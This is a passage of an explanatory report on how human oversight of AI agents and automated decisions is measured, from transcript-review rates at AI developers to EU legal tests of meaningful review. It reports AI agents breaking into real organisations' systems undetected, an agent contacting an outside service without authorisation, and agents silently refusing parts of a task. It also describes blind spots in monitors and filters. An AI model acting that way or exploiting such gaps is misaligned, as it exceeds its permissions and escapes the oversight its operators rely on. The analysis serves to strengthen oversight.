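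Crash reports can still show how an inattentive driver can satisfy a sensor, which may be enough to reveal a design fault such as Ford's resetting timer. They can't show how often this happens, because that also requires data on drives that ended safely. The 34% figure for the Tempe operator comes from a single drive, and the investigation gives no comparable figure for her colleagues. Some of them may have looked down just as much without crashing.

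Even the number of crashes is uncertain. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported Autopilot crashes and set aside about half, some because the data was too poor and others because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. Tesla's cars generally don't report a crash automatically unless it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA therefore based its case on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible, rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates.

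### From the road to the log

Eye tracking is more useful for driving than for reviewing logs because most people who look at a stopped car will understand that they have to brake. The main risk is that a driver whose eyes are on the console can't see it. The faulty deletion command is visible to the reviewer at the database company, but she also has to work out which customers its matching rule will catch. A camera could establish that she never looked at the line, but not that she understood it. Similarly, gaze couldn't reliably identify careful reviewers in the coding experiment.

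Continuous attention also matters less for a reviewer whose approval the agent needs. A car at 45 mph travels about 140 metres during a 6.9-second glance at a phone, but the deletion command doesn't run until the reviewer approves it, even if she leaves her desk. A sensor that alerted her whenever she looked away would measure her presence at the desk and might push her to approve things faster. Such a sensor would make more sense for someone who lets an agent run without approvals and relies on stopping it in time, because that is closer to the test driver's situation.

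The vigilance device stops the train if nobody responds, a feature worth copying in AI agents. An agent can pause when an approval request goes unanswered, which is usually less disruptive than an emergency stop on a railway. The company then has to make sure that a reviewer can't keep the agent going by reflex. An "Are you still monitoring?" prompt has the same weakness as the driver's button. Asking how many rows the next command will delete is better, because the answer changes every time and the reviewer has to find it, though she could still copy the number without thinking about it.

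Software that tracks desk activity can have the same flaw as Ford's timer. If any mouse movement counts as a return to work, a reviewer who nudges the mouse every few minutes will appear to have been present all afternoon. The total time the log is open in front of other windows is a somewhat better measure.

The failure of Uber's managers is most relevant to the database company, because reviewing recordings is the same kind of work as reviewing logs. They checked recordings mainly when somebody complained, so an operator nobody reported could go unwatched indefinitely. The database company can avoid this by having someone recheck a few randomly chosen approvals from every reviewer each week. It should log every recheck, even when it finds nothing wrong, so that it can later report how often it checked.

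## What AI developers report about human review of their own agents

Uber's managers did not count the recordings they watched. OpenAI and Anthropic, which use large numbers of AI agents internally to write code and run experiments, have published some figures of this kind. They show roughly how much of the agents' work automated monitors flag and how little of it reaches a person. Both companies report voluntarily and choose what to count.

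### From millions of transcripts to fifty

The companies count transcripts, also called trajectories, each of which records one agent's run, with its instructions, commands and results. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by deliberate tests. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, conclude that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the trajectories went to human review. A thousand alerts is 0.01% of 10 million trajectories and 0.001% of 100 million.

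In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it monitors its agents through informal monitoring by staff as they use them, automatic monitoring of Claude Code sessions, checks on pull requests, and security monitoring. The company also screens the agents' actions before they run. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The screening covered more than a billion decisions that month, a volume only software can handle, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

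People come in at the end of a separate process that reads transcripts afterwards. Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, more software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50. Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but it has said that monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this to estimate the total:

total transcripts = flagged transcripts ÷ share flagged

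| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million (estimate) | 100% |
| Monitors flag | about 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| People read | about 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The estimate combines figures from two Anthropic publications, a risk report from August and a set of measurements from September. It assumes that both describe the same monitors at about the same level of activity. These may differ, because the September measurements include figures for August, while the risk report covers only up to 15 July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). The estimate also covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. But even if the total is ten times too high, people read no more than one transcript in 100,000.

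These shares cover only dedicated safety review. An engineer who gives an agent a task usually sees some of what it does, and Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. So people look at far more of the agents' work than the table shows, though not necessarily closely. Anthropic also acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

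The two companies also counted different things. OpenAI counted the alerts it sent to people, whereas Anthropic counted the transcripts people reviewed. Sending an alert makes oversight available, but people exercise it only when they open the alert.

### What a small share can't show

Reading a week's 50 transcripts takes one person a little over eight hours at ten minutes each, or 50 hours at an hour each. The share of transcripts read is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone reads them.

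The share can also change even if the reviewers work as before. If Anthropic doubled its number of agents and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the share would halve. The company could restore it by having the same people read 100 transcripts a week and spend half as long on each, but they might then catch fewer problems.

A reviewer who reads the whole transcript can check the filter's summary against it, but one who starts from the summary may look only for what it covers. The database agent's summary, "remove duplicate customer records", was accurate but left out the faulty matching rule.

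### Why developers filter

No company could have people read all of its agents' transcripts. Reading 50 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 people working full-time. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text that OpenAI's agents generated during 88 hours of work on a single mathematical problem.

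Filtering also helps reviewers find more misconduct with the same amount of reading. Suppose that 50 of the 50 million weekly transcripts contain serious misconduct. A team that read 50 random transcripts a week would find one serious case about every 20,000 weeks. If the monitors' 100,000 weekly flags included all 50 serious cases, a team that read 50 random flags a week would find one about every 40 weeks. If the next filter then passed half of the serious cases to reviewers, they would see 25 a week.

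OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, along with other problems. This is some evidence that the monitor works, and a reason to prefer it to waiting for staff to notice something. But it is a fairly low standard, because employees can report only what they happen to see, and the comparison leaves out any misconduct that both they and the monitor missed.

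People who read as few as 50 transcripts could read more. At ten minutes each, about two full-time reviewers could read 500 flags in a week, so the choice between 50 and 500 depends on whether the company thinks the extra reading is worthwhile. Reading all 100,000 flags in a week would take about 420 reviewers. That would be expensive, and reviewers who found one serious case in 2,000 flags would probably develop alert fatigue.

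### What reviewers never see

Pistillo and colleagues argue against relying on monitors because even a perfect reviewer can't catch a problem in a transcript that the software has discarded. They point out that the companies qualify their claims of near-complete coverage; OpenAI, for example, says it monitors "most" deployment settings. They also warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches. If both are versions of the same model, the monitor may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and adding a second monitor of the same kind may not help much.

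In cybersecurity tests that began in April 2026, Anthropic's agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The office of US Representative Greg Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Whether they would have can't be known, but the transcripts existed for months before anyone searched them for this kind of problem.

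Monitoring can also fail in a way that leaves nothing to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms where contractors chatted with Anthropic's models to provide feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the biological weapons filters on these platforms and the recording of flagged chats. About 50,000 people had access. A manager who checked the number of flags during those months would have seen none from these platforms, and could not have told from that number whether the chats were safe.

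In another case, people had access to the output but didn't open it. An article on the news feed of Webull, a broker, reports that Claude agents refused parts of a task and that their operators didn't notice until a manual review three days later. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, which appears to discuss the same case, says in its title that the dashboard was green and nobody opened the notebook. It attributes this to a wider habit of checking progress scores, test results and model-written summaries instead of the work itself.

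In response, Anthropic has extended automated monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has kept some high-risk training environments paused until people can review them. Agents in those environments have to wait for the reviewer, as the database agent does, so a slow review delays them but doesn't let them proceed unreviewed.

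People can find some of what filters hide by reading randomly chosen unflagged transcripts. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong in those 2,600, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.12% of all unflagged transcripts were bad. Out of 50 million transcripts a week, that could still be almost 60,000. To learn about rarer problems, a company has to plant problematic transcripts and see whether they reach a person.

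### Three minutes to look, two and a half hours to stop

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent in a training run contacted an outside service without authorisation. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues use the case to explain a measure they call time to review and patch:

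time to review and patch = time until the flag + time until review + time until the fix

Here the total was up to 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150), and about 90% of it came after a person had started looking. A company that reported only how fast its staff opened alerts would have had an excellent figure despite the long total.

The disclosed times don't explain the delay. The reviewer may have recognised the problem at once but lacked the authority to stop an expensive training run, or may have needed two hours to understand what the agent had done. If authority was the problem, a stop button that reviewers can use without permission would help more than hiring additional reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that says staff should either dismiss a flag quickly as a false alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If that expectation applied here, the stop came about two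 hours late.

Anthropic's reviews usually come later. The company reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is new. This may be fast enough to find patterns of bad behaviour and correct them in training, but it is too slow to prevent damage, since at August's rate the agents take over 200 million actions in a week. Preventing damage depends on the software that screens actions before they run, and when it blocks a single action, the agent can still continue with the rest of its task.

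One incident can't show how quickly OpenAI usually responds. OpenAI published its report on this incident along with other reports of unexpected behaviour, and in September it promised to publish such reports regularly. If future reports also include all three intervals, readers will eventually be able to compare the intervals across incidents, though only for incidents that somebody noticed.

### A backlog of 5,000 flags

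Pistillo and colleagues also consider what would happen if one incident produced 5,000 flags. If people reviewed 50 a week, clearing them would take

5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 weeks

This assumes that no other flags need attention in the meantime. If the usual 50 continue to arrive each week, the reviewers never reduce the backlog at all. The time to clear it depends on how far they can exceed their normal pace:

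| Transcripts read per week | Weeks to clear 5,000, no new flags | Weeks to clear 5,000, with 50 new flags a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Never |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 10 | 11 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 2 |

People now read fifty transcripts a week, and there is no reason to think this is the most they could read. At ten minutes per transcript, about 21 people working full-time could read 5,000 in a week. A large company could find that many people in an emergency, but they might not know what to look for, and reviewers who hurry may miss more. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up its review but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

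Reviewers may also not need to read every flag. Five thousand flags from the same incident probably share a cause, and a reviewer who understood it after ten transcripts could stop all the agents involved. The danger in the example comes mostly from letting the agents run while people read, and a company can avoid much of it by deciding beforehand that a sudden rise in flags will automatically pause the work, as a vigilance device stops a train.

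Anthropic's monitors already produce about 100,000 flags every week, and software filters out nearly all of them before a person sees any. If the filter treated a surge of 5,000 flags like any others, two or three would reach a reviewer and no backlog would appear. The main risk may therefore be that reviewers won't notice the surge, unless someone also tracks how many flags enter the filter.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments treat lengthening review times as a warning. The measure would need careful rules, because a company under pressure can shorten review times by letting AI agents resolve flags without a person. The paper recommends reporting those cases separately. Flags that nobody reviews should also be reported separately, because an average over 50 reviewed transcripts out of 100,000 leaves out the other 99,950.

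### Testing the people behind the monitors

Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI has listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outsiders have tested the automated part more thoroughly. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI system would miss. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Apollo carries out such tests, so it has some interest in recommending more of them, but the companies' statements support its point.

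Its main proposal is to plant flaws across all agent activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. The monitors miss 20, the filter discards another 60 before reviewers see them, and the reviewers fail to recognise 30 of the remaining 120. In total, 110 flaws, or 55%, get through. The reviewers caught 75% of the flaws they saw, and their mistakes account for only 30 of the 110 failures. If the company published only the 55%, readers couldn't tell whether it needed better reviewers or a better filter.

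Testing reviewers with planted flaws is slow because people read so few transcripts. If ten planted flaws reached reviewers each week, they would make up a fifth of the usual reading. Reviewers would soon expect them, and serious cases would be much more common than usual. If only two reached them each week, it would take 25 weeks to collect 50 results, enough to estimate roughly what share of the flaws the team catches.

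Pistillo and colleagues suggest a second planted test for the people who make major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report the share that people override. As with X-rayed bags, the test must also include sound proposals to reveal false alarms. Because these decisions are rare, a company that makes 20 a year can't plant 50 flawed proposals without its managers noticing. It may have to test the managers on past decisions in an exercise instead.

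A company has to say which decisions it will keep for people before it can run this test. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which.

### Tracing defects back to their review

A company can also study the errors that reviewers have already let through, which Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. According to the summary in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the company looks back at defects and at how much human and automated review each had received. For each level of severity, it tracks the number of defects and how long they took to discover.

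An investigator at the database company might list every faulty command discovered in the past six months and record whether a person opened it, how long the review lasted, what the screen showed, and how many days passed before anyone noticed the damage. If reviewers had approved most of the seriously faulty commands in under ten seconds, that would be better evidence of weak oversight than the approval rate. If they had read them for several minutes, she would look first at the screen and the reviewers' training.

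She would also need to know how much review the other commands received. Suppose 12 of the 600 commands that people reviewed later proved faulty, as did 16 of the 400 that only software reviewed. The rates are 2% for human review and 4% for software alone, but the difference may partly depend on which commands the company sends to people. Human review may be more valuable than the comparison suggests if people get the riskiest commands, and may add nothing if they get the simplest.

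A retrospective uses real errors, as the study in Allegheny County did, but it can only include those that somebody has discovered. The latest months will look better than they were because some of their defects haven't surfaced yet, and a company that stopped looking for defects would seem to improve. Chan and colleagues rate the retrospective as the most demanding of their oversight measures for a company to carry out, and they suggest reading it together with other measures. If defects in AI-generated work rise while the company also uses AI for more high-stakes decisions, that is more worrying than either change alone.

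### Asking people to explain the work

Researchers who direct agents also oversee them, alongside the reviewers who read flagged transcripts, and are supposed to understand the results they accept. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. Their analysis of leading open-source AI projects, up to June 2026, found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are weak evidence of careful review, but this fall would be expected if people were struggling to keep up.

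Their proposal, a comprehension audit, tests understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, rather like a student defending a thesis. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them must have adequate understanding. The required depth varies:

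| Aspect of the work | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the code behaves, and how the team worked | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Why the AI model itself behaves as it does | No more than the field generally knows |

If the team fails the audit, it stops developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has corrected the failure, though it can appeal. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal as new because it audits the team's understanding rather than its output, and because an independent assessment of that understanding can halt the work. Companies already report how often people intervene in agents' work, but a person may intervene because she understands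 the code, or may just ask the agent to try again because the output looked wrong. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what value of its published measures would make it slow down.

Auditing a random sample of work is better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at finding a single experiment that nobody checked. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one piece it doesn't understand. If it doesn't understand only 1%, the chance is about 10%.

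A good audit result would show that the team understands the work by the time of the meeting, whether its members reviewed it carefully when they accepted it or studied it the evening before. Even late study would be useful because it may reveal a fault. People who know that an auditor might question them also have a reason to read more closely. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But understanding a design doesn't guarantee noticing a faulty line in it, so an audit can't replace a test with planted flaws.

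Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations, which could make this possible. The evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well the company oversees its agents. That access might let them plant flaws and see which ones the human reviewers catch, if Anthropic includes such tests in their work.

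## What regulators and courts accept as real human review

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what to publish about their human reviewers. For some other uses of AI, European law requires human oversight, and an organisation may have to prove that the oversight was real. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that sift job applications. Data-protection law gives people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. If an employer's software ranks applicants and a recruiter confirms the rejections, the employer has to consider both laws. The database company's agent probably isn't high-risk, since the Act doesn't list removing duplicate records among the uses it covers as high-risk.

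### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, deals mostly with the provider, and its *Article 26* deals with the deployer.

| Clause | Who must act | Duty | Kind of oversight |
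|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use | Available |
| 14(3) | Provider | Build in oversight measures, or identify ones for the deployer to carry out | Available |
| 14(4) | Provider | Enable overseers to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system | Available |
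| 14(5) | Provider and deployer | For remote biometric identification, ensure that nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Exercised |
| 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to its instructions | Exercised, if the instructions require it |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Available |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it presents a risk | Exercised |

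Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what people are able to do. If a recruiter can reverse a rejection, the provider has met the override clause even if she never does. But the article's first paragraph also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A screen that shows a ranking but hides the CV might fail that test, because nobody could spot a bad ranking from it.

Article 26 comes closer to requiring that somebody carries out the oversight. But it sets no limit on how many applications a recruiter may handle in an hour, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The instructions for use could fill part of this gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the provider has to describe the oversight measures in those instructions. If they require recruiters to read each CV before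 confirming a rejection, the employer has a legal duty to make sure that happens, but it has much more freedom if they require only that a qualified person supervise the system. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer version, because their customers want to save staff time.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of it, but the deployer sets the workloads and targets that can make it worse.

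The two-person rule for biometric identification is the clearest demand for exercised oversight. The requirement that the two people check "separately" matters. If each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

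The software for these biometric systems must also record when each use started and ended and who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and deployers must keep them for at least six months. The Act doesn't expressly require a record of what the overseer opened or read. An employer could therefore hold every log the Act requires and still be unable to show that the recruiter had looked at a CV.

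### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

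Under the transitional rules in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool dating from November 2027 indefinitely without coming under Article 26, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

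Guidance is also incomplete. When the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, guidance on how to comply was still to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026), so an employer can't avoid the Act by having a recruiter confirm every rejection.

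### When a person's approval doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

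In guidelines they revised in 2018, European regulators say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's result without influencing it doesn't count as a reviewer. When organisations assess the risks to people's data, they should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

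The EU Court of Justice considered a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving the applicant's credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court didn't say how often a lender would have to depart from the scores to change this result, so a company can't rely on any particular override rate to protect it.

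Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has also said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). This test is sensible because it doesn't treat agreement alone as proof of neglect. A recruiter who agrees with 97% of rankings can still show notes on the applications she read. The ICO added that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so.

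The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, goes further in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), though it says the paper offers no legal interpretation. It advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It calls oversight meaningful if active human involvement improves decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, an employer needs evidence about results as well as evidence that somebody reviewed the applications.

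Some of the paper's examples suggest looking for evidence outside the review log. In Spain, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect good recommendations or poor scrutiny. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff issued automated welfare debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. An investigator would learn more from the managers' instructions and targets than from the staff's approval rate.

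### The newest British and Dutch guidance

Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles allow more automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). Under draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, a decision still counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

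Under the draft described by Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*, a trained person with the relevant data and the power to change the decision must review it before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep clear records. Spot checks aren't enough, because somebody has to review every decision. If a recruiter checks 50 of 1,000 rejections, the other 950 are still automated. Rereading a random sample can show how well a reviewer works, but it doesn't add human involvement to decisions nobody reviewed. The EDPS also points out that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, when the harm may already have occurred.

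Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that, under the draft, designing or building an automated system is not meaningful involvement in the decisions it makes, so an employer cannot count that work as human review.

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also emphasises timing. Its advice on automated risk selection, for example when a public body picks people for inspection, would allow such selection without a specific law if the body has dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then makes a meaningful assessment (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In a letter the following year, the regulator required that significant consequences follow only after that assessment (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It also published general guidance on meaningful human intervention, announced in its *Better decision-making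 with AI* (2025). Several people who responded to the consultation asked about the guidance's legal status, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

The rules and guidance name different records and facts to examine:

| Source | What to record or examine | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | System logs; for biometric identification, times of use and the verifiers' names | What the verifiers looked at |
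| European guidelines of 2018 | The degree of human involvement and its stage in the process | Whether practice matches the description |
| ICO | Routine agreement, evidence of genuine assessment, and reviewers' authority | How much evidence is enough for one decision |
| EDPS | Reliance on outputs, time available, training, alert fatigue, and whether reviewers judge before seeing the system's answer | What level of reliance is too high |
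| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Whether a person intervened before significant consequences, and regular checks for discrimination | Whether the intervention was any good |

The EDPS adds that an organisation may ask reviewers to explain why they reject an output. Those reasons would reveal little about review as a whole unless the employer also had reasons for a sample of approvals and a record of each recruiter's caseload. A note such as "CV checked" is weak evidence of careful review if the recruiter handled 400 applications that afternoon.

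Employers find such proof difficult to produce. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that showing human involvement was not tokenistic was a key challenge raised at a discussion the ICO held on recruitment. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, suggests recording the circumstances of each decision, including what the reviewer saw, the system's reported confidence and whether the reviewer could still intervene. In a reply, Royce Priem notes that some of these facts are lost unless software captures them at the time. Phiri promotes a framework for such records and so has an interest in the idea, but the records would help an investigator distinguish a careless reviewer from one whose screen did not show the problem.

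### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

Investigators can infer a lot from review time, as an American dispute shows. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the health insurer Cigna used to reject claims. Software checked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures on the claim, and company doctors then approved the denials in batches. Using internal records, the journalists calculated that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

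Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for checking the codes on common, low-cost procedures. The review took place after treatment, so in the company's view it didn't deny anyone care, and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the proposed class action and let the rest proceed. One issue is whether the company broke the terms of health plans that leave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed the claims.

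If the journalists' figures are right, they put a limit on how many claims the doctors could have read:

largest possible share read = average time ÷ shortest time needed to read one claim

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a doctor needs at least 30 seconds to read a patient's file, the doctors could have read at most 12,000 files in that time, or 4% of the claims, however they divided their time. This assumes that the records captured all the time they spent on the claims, including any reading before they opened a batch.

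The average can't show that the denials were wrong. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a mismatch might be enough to reject the claim, and a doctor might add little by reading the file. But then the software has made the decision, and the doctor's signature isn't evidence of medical judgement.

A long average review time is weaker evidence of real review than a short one is of cursory review. A recruiter who spends four minutes on each of half her applications and approves the rest unread has a respectable average of two minutes, so an investigator needs to see the time spent on each decision.

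### Can an oversight rule protect a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to provide oversight that research suggests they mostly can't provide. He argued that such policies can do harm by giving faulty algorithms a legitimacy they don't deserve. An agency can defend a system it should never have bought by promising that a person will catch its errors, and then blame that person for the errors she misses.

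The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organisations may also test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to correct it.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's proposal before the agency adopted it.

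Defenders of oversight rules can reply that oversight can work alongside other safeguards. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks, test their systems and make them appropriately accurate. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those steps, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by saying that the recruiter oversees it. People sometimes correct a system, as the call workers in Allegheny County did when a fault produced wrong risk scores. If the law dropped the oversight requirement, agencies might keep using the same faulty systems with nobody able to stop them.

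This is a good argument for keeping the requirement, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance, but it doesn't require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Adding such a rule would address much of his objection without removing the human reviewer. Johann Laux's proposals, which the EDPS summarises, would similarly require organisations to justify their systems in detailed reports and publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

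### The reviewer's privacy

A log that proves the recruiter read an application also records how she spent her day, so the GDPR protects her as well as the applicants. Her employer needs a lawful basis for collecting the data, and her consent is rarely enough, because employees can't easily refuse. The employer also has to tell her what it records and why, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. National employment law may add requirements, such as involving a works council.

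Simple records are easier to justify under these principles. An employer can readily explain why it needs to know which reviewer decided on an application, when she opened it and what she decided, but it would find it harder to justify filming her face or recording her screen all day. It is also hard to call a measure necessary if it is ineffective, as the gaze and heart sensors were in the coding experiment.

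The purpose for which an employer collects data also limits how it can use that data later. An employer that collects review times to choose which decisions to recheck can't assume it may also use them to set pay. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, except where data-protection law provides otherwise.

Software that uses AI to score reviewers could itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. From December 2027, an employer would need competent people to oversee any new system of this kind, and would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

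Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer would break this rule by using a camera system to infer from a recruiter's face that she was frustrated. Detecting fatigue is different, because the Act's introductory text treats it as a physical state and mentions systems that detect it in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A tool that only tracks where a recruiter looks on the screen may also fall outside the ban, but it could be covered if it used her eye movements to infer that she was bored.

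Article 22 can apply to the reviewer too. If software automatically dismissed a recruiter because her reviews were too short, the dismissal would be a solely automated decision with a serious effect on her. A manager who confirmed it without looking at her work would be giving the kind of token approval that the European guidelines reject.
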